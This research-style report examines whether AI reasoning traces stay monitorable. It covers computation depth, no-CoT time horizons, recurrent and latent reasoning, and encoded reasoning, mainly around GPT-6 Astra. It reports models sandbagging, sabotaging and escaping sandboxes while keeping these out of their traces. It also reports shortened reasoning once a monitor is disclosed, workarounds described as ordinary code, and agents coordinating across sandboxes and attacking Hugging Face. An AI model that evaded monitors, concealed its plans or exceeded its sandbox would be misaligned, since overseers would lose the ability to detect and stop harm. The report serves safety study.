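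Operations that can run side by side add no depth. Adding eight numbers takes three steps, because a network can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last two. In general, adding $n$ numbers takes about $\log_2 n$ steps. Doubling a layer's width therefore adds only one step to each sum, while doubling the number of layers doubles the depth.

By this count, the smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family has a depth of at most 4,490 steps, and the largest has a depth of at most 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds 20 steps to the larger figure. These are upper limits because there may be a shorter way to compute the same function.

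Redwood Research uses a slightly different set of elementary operations, so its figures aren't comparable with those for Gemma. For a standard Transformer with $L$ layers, $d$ internal numbers per token and a text of $S$ tokens, its estimate is

$$\text{depth}\approx L\left(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\right).$$

A model with 100 layers, 8,192 numbers per token and a text of 131,072 tokens would have a depth of about 8,600. Redwood Research found no open-weight reasoning model with a depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Unlike a test of monitorability, the calculation doesn't require a trained model, so developers can do it before training.

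A long trace doesn't increase opaque depth, because each written token restarts the count. Notes, summaries and messages between agents also restart it if they are in text. Redwood Research defines readable text permissively, so a low depth guarantees only that long reasoning passes through words, which people may not be able to follow.

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, suggests that the limit matters for planning. If some widely believed conjectures are true, a shallow network can't solve certain problems that a computer can solve efficiently by working step by step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that one such problem is choosing a series of actions in a Markov decision process, a standard model of planning under uncertainty. But these results describe what happens as problems grow indefinitely, so a developer can't use them to work out how complicated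 a plan must be before a network with a depth of 10,000 fails to find it.

### Measuring silent ability in human minutes

In *Think Fast* (2026), Gould, Ward and colleagues tested how well models answer questions immediately, without writing out any reasoning. They used more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks and estimated how long each question takes a person. Most of the benchmarks ask for a single-token answer, so the model has to find it in one forward pass.

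The researchers then fitted a curve to the results. If $t$ is the time that a person needs, the model's chance of success is

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k}.$$

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of time. Here $h$ is the no-CoT time horizon, the task length, in human time, at which the curve crosses 50%, and $k$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Before fitting, the researchers subtracted the success a model would get by guessing. They also gave every benchmark equal weight so one with thousands of questions wouldn't dominate the result.

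They found that the horizon had doubled roughly every year. Using data up to April 2026, they forecast that it could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and put it at 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-5.5 had an estimated horizon of 3 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Most of that uncertainty comes from how much performance varies between benchmarks that take people about the same time.

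### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 the team ran Astra on 37 of the benchmarks and published the results in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. OpenAI doesn't let the public turn off Astra's reasoning, so the team chose a low reasoning setting and told the model to answer immediately without planning or checking. With this setup, Astra wrote no reasoning tokens.

| Test, answered without a trace | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
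|---|---:|---:|
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder version) | 1% | 55% |
| Following a chain of up to ten look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Tower of London (a planning puzzle) | 37% | 70% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen (an arithmetic grid puzzle) | 3% | 15% |

Astra equalled or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and its average score across all 37 was 19.5 percentage points higher. The two models had different prompts and settings, which may explain a little of the gap, but hardly a rise from 1% to 55%.

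Turning these scores into a horizon is much harder, because fitting the curve requires tasks that the model fails, and there were too few. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and the suite has few tasks that take people many hours. The real short-answer tasks alone gave an estimate of 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit.

The team therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take a person 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. That brought the estimate down to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. When the team instead left out the benchmarks that Astra had nearly mastered, the estimate was 9 minutes. Varying the number and length of the imaginary benchmarks gave typical estimates from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours. The team's best guess was 15 to 40 minutes.

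A reader of the post asked what justified the assumption, since it contradicted the curve fitted to the real data. The team replied that Astra fails many puzzles that take people only a few minutes, so it would surely fail some very long ones. The assumption is reasonable for 96-hour tasks but harsh for two-hour tasks, where even the curve fitted with the imaginary failures gives Astra a success rate of about 26%. The estimate could instead be too high if the benchmarks happen to suit Astra. The range of 15 to 40 minutes is therefore a judgement about what a better set of tasks would have shown.

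The UK AI Security Institute separately reached a similar figure using only mathematics questions. In September it estimated Astra's horizon at about 30 minutes. By December its figure was about 40 minutes for a strong competition student, against at most about 6 minutes for the models it had tested earlier, 凤凰网科技 reported. The institute cautioned in September, in OpenAI's system card for Astra, that contamination might have inflated the estimate, since Astra could have recalled some answers if the questions or close variants were in its training data. Contaminated mathematics questions wouldn't explain the gains on pattern puzzles or chains of look-ups, though, so the increase in silent ability is probably real even if the number of minutes is too high.

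### Meaningless tokens that help

The team also tested whether extra text with no content would help Astra. They added the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on to the end of each question, up to a chosen length, and still allowed no written reasoning. In competition mathematics, where accuracy was 77% without this filler, 50 filler tokens raised it by 6.5 percentage points and 500 raised it by 12.4. Using 1,000 gave no further gain.

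Filler gives the network more places to compute in parallel, but it doesn't lengthen the chain of successive steps. With 500 extra tokens, a model might try several approaches to a problem at once, or work on separate parts of it, and combine the results in the higher layers.

Wei and colleagues in 2022 and Lanham and colleagues in 2023 tried rows of dots, which gave their models no such benefit. Astra's benefit also varied by task. Filler added about 4 points on graduate-level science questions, but ten filler tokens lowered accuracy by 14 points on a set of numerical questions about strategic deception.

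The result supports Schulz's warning that evaluators who simply remove the trace may underestimate a model. A working agent usually has thousands of tokens of code and tool results in its input. Some of that text might serve as filler, although this experiment tested only counting.

### Recurrent depth and latent reasoning

Filler adds room for parallel work within the same number of steps. A change in the network's design can add steps.

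Recurrent depth, also called a looped Transformer, increases a model's effective depth by reusing layers. A network that runs 60 layers twice before writing each token has about the same depth as an ordinary network with 120 layers, but stores the parameters for only 60. In some versions the number of loops can vary, so a developer could let a model do more computation on harder questions without writing more text.

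Latent reasoning goes further and replaces written steps with internal numbers. In COCONUT, a design that researchers at Meta published in 2024, the model feeds the numbers from its top layer back in at the bottom as the next "thought", instead of choosing a word as an ordinary model would. Each of these steps lengthens the chain as much as a written token does, but produces no text for a monitor to read.

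| Design | What returns to the bottom of the network | Longest unreadable chain with 60 layers |
|---|---|---:|
| Standard Transformer | Written tokens | 60 layers |
| Recurrent depth, two loops | Internal numbers once, then a written token | 120 layers |
| Latent reasoning, 1,000 steps | Internal numbers at every step | 60,000 layers |
| Memory made of internal numbers | Internal numbers from earlier sessions | No fixed limit |

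Recurrent depth with a few loops is closer to an ordinary network with more layers than to full latent reasoning. Safety researchers worry about it partly because the same mechanism can run for many more loops.

A model that writes readable text may also reason in a form people can't read. Redwood Research points to full-bandwidth Transformers, which carry internal numbers forward alongside the words they write. Such a model could produce a normal-looking trace while using those numbers to carry out a much longer chain of reasoning.

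Other designs fall between these cases. Some networks include components that update a running state from one token to the next, so part of the chain grows with the length of the text. The Chinese model Kimi K3 has such components, and Redwood Research finds its extra depth somewhat concerning. Redwood attributes the high figure for another Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to a flaw in the measure, which counts long chains of trivial operations as if they were substantial. Text diffusion models draft a whole passage at once and revise it repeatedly. Their depth is low if people can read each draft, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that a series of drafts may not show the reasoning as a trace often does.

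### The dispute over Astra's architecture

At the start of September 2026, The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth. Its source, who knew about Astra's development, said the technique had improved performance but would make Astra and similar models reveal less of their thinking. The article added that this wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra, but that people inside OpenAI and elsewhere worried about developers taking the technique further.

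Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, was among the most alarmed. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) quotes his remark that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head". Greenblatt thought the report might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. He accepted that the recurrence looked limited and that Astra still relied partly on written reasoning, but he feared that OpenAI would scale the technique up until its models reasoned almost entirely in internal numbers. His colleague Buck Shlegeris shared this fear.

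Pachocki replied within hours that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". If competitors wrongly believed that OpenAI had given up on readable reasoning, they might give it up themselves. He said that Astra's depth of computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which reassured some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called this great news and concluded that the increase in depth was minor.

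Pachocki's statement rules out anything like the thousand silent steps in the table. It is less informative about how Astra differs from the models just before it, because it compares Astra with GPT-4, which dates from 2023. Redwood Research thinks OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If GPT-4 had a depth of 100 units and Astra's predecessor 67, Astra could have a depth of 200, three times its predecessor's, and still be within a factor of two of GPT-4. Redwood Research considers a doubling or tripling over the predecessor possible, and notes that even a doubling would equal years of growth at the usual pace.

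The two sides also disagreed about how much of the decline in monitorability came from the architecture. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its trace. Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence, not to the architecture. Pachocki likewise wrote that monitoring was getting worse for reasons independent of design changes. In November, Redwood Research still called the cause unclear and judged the public evidence consistent with greater depth contributing significantly.

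Astra's ability to work things out without writing them down rose much faster than expected. The middle of its estimated range is close to the level that *Think Fast* had forecast for the end of the decade. A departure that large suggests a cause besides steady progress, and recurrent depth is an obvious candidate. But the trend was already uncertain, and OpenAI's pretraining had also improved sharply in the months before Astra. OpenAI could separate the two possible causes by training two models on the same data, one with loops and one without. Outsiders can't do this with Astra because they don't have its data or its design.

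### Better prediction, less need to write

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on 10 November, gives some support to both sides. OpenAI found that better pretraining and some architectural changes both improve models' ability to reason without writing it down. In its summary, OpenAI doesn't say how much of Astra's decline is due to each.

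The study measures pretraining by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_N$,

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

If a model always gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers calculate it for the base model, which has been pretrained but hasn't yet learned to write long traces.

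Learning to predict text better plausibly improves a model's silent reasoning, because human writing often leaves out intermediate steps. For example, a textbook may state the answer to a problem without the working. To predict that answer, the model has to calculate it within a single forward pass, and pretraining rewards it for doing so.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's perplexity figures on 22 November and proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the figures barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. They then improved greatly by GPT-6.2, and OpenAI's next internal model is better still. So for most of the period when researchers came to rely on reasoning traces, OpenAI's progress came mainly from training after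 pretraining and from the move to reasoning models, whose extra ability depends on text. Pretraining is now improving again, which adds ability that doesn't need text.

OpenAI calculated these figures on only a small amount of text. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is. Companies also divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, so their models' perplexities aren't directly comparable.

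*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also supports the link to silent reasoning that OpenAI's study found. It collects evidence that the perplexity of base models correlates strongly with the finished models' ability to solve problems without a chain of thought, and calls on every frontier developer to publish this relationship for its own models. It adds that architectural improvements can raise silent ability further. A correlation across generations of models can't isolate one cause, since newer models tend to differ from older ones in many ways.

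If pretraining accounts for much of the change, models can keep getting better at reasoning without writing it down even if they keep the standard architecture. That architecture would still limit the number of steps available, because better pretraining only helps a network use a fixed number of steps more effectively. More loops or latent reasoning would raise that number.

### What a horizon in minutes means for hidden planning

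A horizon of 30 minutes means that the task takes a person 30 minutes, not that the model spends that long on hidden thought. On most of these tests, Astra found the answer in one forward pass. This result weakens Roger's 2023 comparison of a model's successive steps with a human brain's. On many of these tasks, networks evidently use their steps more efficiently than brains do, which Roger had said was possible.

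The horizon is the task length at which the model fails half the time. Under the same assumptions that gave Astra a horizon of 19 minutes at 50% reliability, its horizon at 80% was only 1.5 minutes. A plan that needed five independent parts to succeed, each with an even chance, would work about 3% of the time. If the plan were covert, each failure could also expose it.

Astra's ability varies widely by task. The team could fit a usable horizon to 16 benchmarks, and these ran from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for judging from an agent's actions whether it was committing sabotage. Much of a person's time on the sabotage task presumably goes into reading, which a network does in parallel. The typical horizon was 2 to 3 minutes, although this leaves out the benchmarks that Astra had nearly mastered. On the Tower of London puzzle, which requires planning a sequence of moves, the horizon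 was about 17 seconds. But Astra scored 85% on open-ended questions about strategic deception, up from 36% for GPT-5.5, so poor results on puzzles don't show that it would plan poorly against an overseer.

One reader of the Astra estimate argued that even four minutes of planning is enough for a model to consider whether to escape and which harmless-looking actions would help, and that it can repeat such planning any number of times during a long task. However, a standard Transformer can't build one long chain of reasoning from repeated silent thinking unless each conclusion affects what it writes or does. It can work out a conclusion again from the same text, but both that work and any further reasoning must fit within the same number of layers.

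An agent can get around this limit by acting. Suppose it silently decides to copy a configuration file and gives an innocent reason for doing so. The copied file then appears in its input, and the agent can silently work out what to do with it next. It could complete a long task this way without ever planning every step in advance. A monitor could examine the complete record of its actions, but the agent might never write down its plan.

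Another reader thought that 15 to 60 minutes still wouldn't be enough for a model to evade good monitors or copy itself out of a competently run company. That may be right for operations that would take experts days to plan. But long before Astra, models could probably decide silently to skip one security check. The new results matter most for harms that a skilled person could work out in a few minutes to an hour. For those, developers can no longer assume that a model would have to write the plan down, and they need to test how well it can do the harmful task itself without written reasoning.

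## Whether models can control or disguise what their reasoning shows

A model that has to write out its reasoning may still have some choice about what it writes. It could leave out the incriminating part, describe it in innocent terms, or put it in a code that only it understands. In early 2026 the evidence suggested that models could do little of this. Six months later GPT-6 Astra was good at leaving things out, although nobody has shown that it can reason in such a code.

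### Following instructions about the trace

CoT controllability is how well a model can obey instructions about what its trace contains while still doing the task. In March 2026 OpenAI published CoT-Control, a benchmark that measures this with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task takes a problem from an existing test of knowledge, tool use or programming and adds one instruction about the trace. For example, a model may have to answer a graduate-level science question while reasoning only in lowercase letters. The score is the share of traces that follow the instruction.

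Writing in lowercase doesn't hide anything from a monitor, but OpenAI used instructions like this because it is hard to recreate all the reasons a model might have for evading oversight. A model that can't keep capital letters out of its reasoning probably can't keep a plan out of it either. However, the benchmark covers only a few kinds of control, and OpenAI acknowledged that models may be better or worse at the kinds they would need to evade oversight.

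The 13 models that OpenAI tested scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so misunderstanding alone did not explain these failures. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the scores slightly. An automated search for better prompts also helped, but the gains mostly disappeared on new types of instruction. OpenAI did not know why the models controlled their reasoning so poorly.

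Larger open-weight models did somewhat better than smaller ones, while longer reasoning made models worse. Simple arithmetic suggests one reason for the effect of length. If a model has a chance $q$ of slipping at each token, and the slips are independent, its chance of getting through $n$ tokens without one is

$$P(\text{no slip})=(1-q)^n.$$

If a model slipped once per 1,000 tokens on average, it would write 100 tokens without a slip 90% of the time, 1,000 tokens 37% of the time, and 10,000 tokens less than 0.01% of the time. Hiding a plan also gets harder as the reasoning gets longer, because one careless sentence can reveal the plan.

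OpenAI concluded in March that models' control over their written reasoning was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at that point. It described the benchmark as an early warning and promised to report results for future frontier models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

### The jump with GPT-6 Astra

Scores rose sharply in September. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra did better on all three question sets OpenAI reported and on all eight types of instruction. Judging by OpenAI's November study, reinforcement learning and model-generated data may have contributed.

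Comparing traces of equal length matters because short traces are easier to control and Astra tends to write shorter ones than Sol. The gap between them is therefore probably wider in everyday use than these figures suggest. Under the formula above, Astra would need to slip only about 3.7 times less often than Sol to produce the difference. Some failures were more than occasional slips, though. In one published example, GPT-5.5 spent much of its trace discussing whether to obey and never did.

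Another example shows why the change is worrying. Astra had to identify an official from a nickname, with instructions to think about anything else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near a window, then gave the right answer. The trace was legible but contained nothing about how Astra had found the answer. But the task only required recalling a name, so the example doesn't show that Astra can work through a hard problem while writing about something else.

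The UK AI Security Institute found in its own test that Astra followed the constraint in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. These figures are not directly comparable with OpenAI's, but the direction is the same. The models again had considerably less control over longer stretches of reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, the institute reported in December that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The models had explicit instructions to leave the content out, and the institute gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

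The effect of length therefore offers some protection on long tasks, but less as models improve, because a model that needs 1,000 tokens for a task that used to take 10,000 has far fewer chances to slip.

### Omissions that nobody asked for

A reasoning trace can become less informative even when no one tells the model to hide anything. When OpenAI ran Astra through the monitorability tests that Guan and colleagues designed, its reasoning was less informative to monitors than Sol's for most trace lengths. Most of the difference came from shorter traces that left out or weakened the evidence, and Astra more often wrote almost no reasoning, or none.

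In three of the tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length. Even with longer traces, it remained in a test of destructive actions and in one on health questions that included a patient's opinion. In these two tests, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the justification in the trace seemed independent of the change. The hint experiments found the same kind of omission in older models.

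On coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, Astra also often presented a workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more openly described bypassing the restriction. OpenAI thought this was consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning, but did not consider it clear evidence of deliberate concealment. A flattering description can mislead a monitor even if the model had no intention to deceive.

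Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol. Part of this was a real improvement, because Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. But in a test on leaking confidential figures, Astra was easier to catch because it hid the figures less skilfully, and OpenAI found no sign that it was trying less hard.

### Astra's attempts to evade a monitor

OpenAI also told Astra to do something harmful without getting caught, then gave the monitors the transcript with that instruction removed. The results depended on what the monitors could read and on whether the harm required a visible action.

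| What OpenAI told Astra to do covertly | Monitor that read only the reasoning | Monitor that also saw the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage simulated versions of OpenAI's internal services | Astra evaded it much more often than Sol did | Astra almost never evaded it |
| Break out of a sandbox | Astra evaded it, especially at low reasoning effort | Astra never evaded it |
| Do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects | It caught less than 11% of cases | It caught almost none |
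| Do badly on programming tasks | It caught none | It caught 2.1% |

Astra could often keep sabotage and sandbox escapes out of its reasoning, but its actions revealed them. In the sandbox test, it was more likely to mention its secret task when it reasoned for longer.

The near-perfect result on sabotage came from a monitor that OpenAI had tailored to the test and allowed to raise many false alarms. OpenAI's production system also ranks each flag by urgency, and only top-priority flags page the security team. Astra sometimes managed to avoid a top-priority flag. A monitor can therefore detect sabotage without alerting anyone in time to stop it.

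Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, was much harder to catch. On the dangerous-subject questions, both Astra and Sol lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9% when told to do badly. When the models were told to avoid detection, a monitor that read the trace specifically for signs of sandbagging caught nearly all of Sol's cases but less than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

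In the last column of the table, the monitor was the first layer of OpenAI's production system, which looks for misbehaviour in general. On these questions, it caught almost none of the sandbagging by either model. It missed sandbagging that Sol had failed to hide, since the specialised monitor found the evidence in Sol's traces. Better monitors could fix that problem, but they can't recover evidence that Astra never wrote down.

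When OpenAI asked Astra to be less monitorable on coding tasks, monitors also caught less of its cheating. Asking it to be more monitorable did not help the monitors. A model that can make itself harder to monitor could reason openly while developers measure its monitorability and become harder to read afterwards, which would make the measurements misleading.

These tests measure what Astra can do when told to, not how often it would evade a monitor without being told to. OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. The UK institute concluded that Astra has abilities that could let it evade monitoring, but did not test whether it succeeds.

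### When a model knows that it has a reader

In one test, Astra became harder to monitor without being told to hide anything. OpenAI set up a honeypot, a planted target that an agent should leave alone, and told Astra to attack it because Astra rarely did so otherwise. When the prompt did not mention monitoring, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When a message told Astra that such a monitor was in place, Astra wrote far less reasoning and the catch rate fell substantially. In some successful attacks at the highest effort settings, Astra wrote no reasoning at all. A monitor with access to everything still caught every attack.

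OpenAI took this as evidence that Astra has some tendency to evade monitors when it knows about them. But the message also told Astra what the monitor could not see, and a model trained to pick up on what people want might have treated that as a request to hide. And in the sandbagging test on dangerous-subject questions, a sentence about monitoring made no noticeable difference without an instruction to evade. The evidence that Astra evades monitors spontaneously is therefore mixed.

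Models also bring up testing and monitoring on their own. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, as 凤凰网科技 reported. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for written reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. It uses "oversight gaming" only when the model acts on such reasoning and undermines the evaluation by doing so. The 96% figure is not a rate of deception, because a model may notice a test and carry on as normal.

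Experiments are harder to interpret when models already expect their reasoning to be read. Researchers may compare a model that has been told about a monitor with one that hasn't, but the second model may still expect readers. Results also become harder to interpret as models gain more control over their written reasoning. If a newer model mentions evaluation in only 20% of runs, it may suspect tests less often, or it may have stopped writing its suspicions down.

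### Reasoning in code

A model can hide reasoning by leaving it out of the trace only if it doesn't need to write that reasoning down. Encoded reasoning would remove this restriction, because the model could write out a long calculation in text that appears to be about something else.

Roger and Greenblatt showed in 2023 that language models can, in principle, disguise their reasoning. They trained models to use encoded steps, which improved the models' performance even though a reader could not understand them. Because the researchers built the codes and trained the models to use them, the experiment doesn't show that a model would develop a code by itself. As a defence, they proposed paraphrasing the reasoning, which could remove nearly all the hidden information.

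The test Schulz described for a private code also relies on paraphrasing. If a model does worse after a second model rewords its trace, something in the original wording mattered.

But that something need not be a code. The second model might drop a digit or blur a technical distinction. Researchers can check for this, as in the test by Anwar and colleagues, by giving the original and reworded text to a comparable model that can't use the code. Suppose rewording lowers the suspected model's success rate from 80% to 60%, and the comparison model's from 75% to 72%. Ordinary damage would then explain about 3 points of the 20-point drop, leaving 17 unexplained.

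Paraphrasing every trace as a permanent safeguard would make the system generate about twice as many tokens, if the reworded text is as long as the original, and the agent would have to wait for each reworded passage before continuing. Code and exact figures can't be reworded much. A monitor should also see the original trace, because the paraphrase could hide that the model had started to write strangely.

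OpenAI ran the most recent test for encoded reasoning in a frontier model on Astra. While doing a software task, Astra also had to secretly solve a mathematics problem and hide the numerical answer in its code. OpenAI chose problems that normally took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 output tokens, so that it would need to reason in writing. Another model, Sol, could solve some of these problems on their own but almost always failed them when it had to solve them alongside another task. Astra solved them, but a monitor that had access to both its reasoning and its actions always detected the extra mathematics.

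OpenAI concluded that Astra probably can't hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. The result is good evidence against a hidden code that can carry thousands of tokens of reasoning. But the monitor's task was easier than it would be in practice, because it was already looking for irrelevant mathematics, which also stands out in a programming task. The test could not rule out short hidden signals, which would need far less capacity than a long calculation.

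Strange wording is a separate problem. The UK institute found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than its predecessors and more often uses phrases whose meaning is unclear. Its raw reasoning is still generally understandable, and the institute expects more context would explain some of the odd phrases. The institute also has preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning becomes less legible later in a long task. A monitor that relies on summaries would not detect this decline. In the institute's tests, up to 80% of the summaries were also missing on long simulated cyberattacks.

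### Is evasion limited to easy tasks?

OpenAI inferred from the mathematics test that the risk of evasion may be "largely bounded" to harmful tasks that Astra can complete without writing out its reasoning. If so, developers could concentrate on what a model can do without written reasoning and rely on monitoring for the rest. Astra can already do substantial tasks without written reasoning, equivalent to roughly 15 to 40 minutes of human work by the best available estimate.

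Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected that a task may require a model to write out its reasoning without requiring it to write anything incriminating. He compared the model to a revolutionary who knows the secret police will read his notebook, and who can't write down the plot but can still use the notebook for train times. A model could similarly use its trace for the innocent-looking parts of a plan and leave out what they are for.

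OpenAI's own sandbagging result supports the objection. Doing a programming task well can require a lot of written reasoning, but deciding to do it badly takes very little. Astra kept that decision out of its trace, and the monitor reading the trace caught nothing. Effective monitoring depends on how much reasoning the harmful part of a task needs, rather than how much the whole task needs.

The objection also has limits, because innocent notes are useful to a conspirator only if they look relevant to something legitimate. A monitor that has the agent's official task could flag an agent that is supposed to be fixing a display bug but is working out when the security staff change shifts. Flagging the same notes would be much harder if the agent's official task were to schedule those shifts.

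### Which part of the task needs the trace

An October 2026 paper from researchers in Germany, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, makes this distinction precise. Like the tests by Guan and colleagues, it separates influence (why the model gave an answer), process (which steps it took) and outcome (whether the result has some property, such as containing a cheat). Astra's sandbagging concerns influence, its hidden mathematics concerns process, and its sabotage concerns outcome.

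The paper then defines levels of necessity, using the example of a model that diagnoses patients while a monitor tries to detect whether a patient's age influenced the diagnosis.

| Level | How necessary the trace is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model may not need the trace at all | The diagnosis is easy enough to make immediately |
| 1 | The model needs the trace to reach the answer | It has to convert laboratory values in writing, but can then take age into account in a single pass |
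| 2 | The model can't process the monitored factor separately from the trace | Age subtly biases the written reasoning that leads to the diagnosis |
| 3.m | The model must devote at least *m* consecutive forward passes mainly to the factor | It has to reason at length about age itself |

Defenders of monitoring usually respond to the hint experiments by saying that they took place at level 0, where a trace may merely justify an answer the model has already found. The German researchers looked for failures at levels 1 and 2. They counted a trace as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without it.

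To measure influence, they added or removed one attribute and compared the results. Let $p_1$ be the chance that the model gives the target answer when the attribute is present, and $p_0$ the chance when it is absent, both with a trace. Then

$$R=\frac{\max(0,\,p_1-p_0)}{p_1}$$

is a minimum estimate of the share of target answers that the attribute influenced. If the model gets a diagnosis right 40% of the time with the attribute and 30% without it, the attribute influenced at least a quarter of the correct answers. If $a$ is the share of traces behind those answers that acknowledge the influence, the monitorability score is

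$$M=\min\left(1,\frac{a}{R}\right).$$

A model that acknowledges the attribute in 5% of those traces would score 0.05/0.25, or 0.2. The researchers calculated scores only when the attribute changed the answer rate by more than 8 percentage points, to avoid penalizing traces for omitting an attribute that had little effect.

On a hard diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed a reasoning trace, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never acknowledged either influence. Because the models needed the traces to reach these answers, the omissions can't be dismissed by treating the traces as explanations invented afterwards. There were failures at levels 0, 1 and 2 in the wider experiments, which covered four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families.

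Using a patient's sex in a diagnosis may be good medicine, so the result is not evidence of misbehaviour. The result also describes only groups of traces, because the method can't identify which individual answers the attribute influenced. An AI judge decided what counted as an acknowledgement. Even so, an unwanted bias could affect a necessary trace in the same way without appearing in it.

The failures at levels 1 and 2 all concern influence and don't contradict OpenAI's mathematics test. Solving a long problem in secret takes many consecutive steps devoted to it, so it belongs at level 3 with a large *m*. The German researchers expect monitoring to work there, but they have not tested this. They also assume that the reasoning is legible, that training has not put direct pressure on the trace, and that the model has no strong control over what it writes. Astra's results cast doubt on the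 last assumption.

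## What happens when text returns through notes, tools and other agents

Most of the tests of Astra's control over its reasoning used one agent working alone, and a monitor could read its whole trace. On a long task, a monitor may also have to find text from outside that trace and work out who wrote it.

### One task, several records

Suppose a company has an agent match a year's payments to invoices. Twelve payments have no matching invoice. In its trace, the agent considers that they might be fraudulent, then enters them as bank fees so that it can move on. To save space, the software drops this trace and keeps only the agent's commands and visible replies. The history still grows too long, so the software later replaces it with a summary. The agent also saves a note for its next session. In that session it opens the ledger and finds its own twelve entries, which now look like any other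 data. It then tells another agent that prepares the tax return that the ledger is ready.

| Point in the task | What carries over | What a monitor needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| The software drops the trace | Twelve entries marked "bank fees", without the doubt about fraud | The original trace |
| A summary replaces the history | "All payments reconciled" | The full history next to the summary |
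| The agent saves a note | "Unmatched payments are usually bank fees" | The session that produced the note, and a list of the sessions that read it |
| A tool returns the ledger | Entries that look like facts from the bank | Who wrote each entry, and when |
| The tax agent reads a message | "The ledger is ready" | The message and both agents' traces |

A monitor could read all of the tax agent's trace without finding the problem, even if the trace were complete, legible and faithful. Storing the original trace would preserve the evidence. But someone investigating the tax return wouldn't know which of the company's thousands of traces to open unless the company had also recorded which sessions used the twelve entries.

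In the experiments by Das and colleagues and by Liang and colleagues, text from one session led agents in later sessions to carry out a bad goal or skip a safety check. The researchers chose what the later agents would read, whereas in July 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents decided themselves what to write and whom to tell.

### A message board that nobody planned

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to exploit the weakness to retrieve secret data, called a flag. The agents worked in separate sandboxes and weren't supposed to communicate. But they all installed software from the same internal store, and discovered they could leave text there for one another.

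*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The three investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident, using a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning traces. The agents involved were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Around 95% of those involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

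The board began when an agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of the activity. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from those 198.

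The board let plans outlast the agents that made them. About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the new agent went on to coordinate hundreds of others. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received assignments traceable to the new agent.

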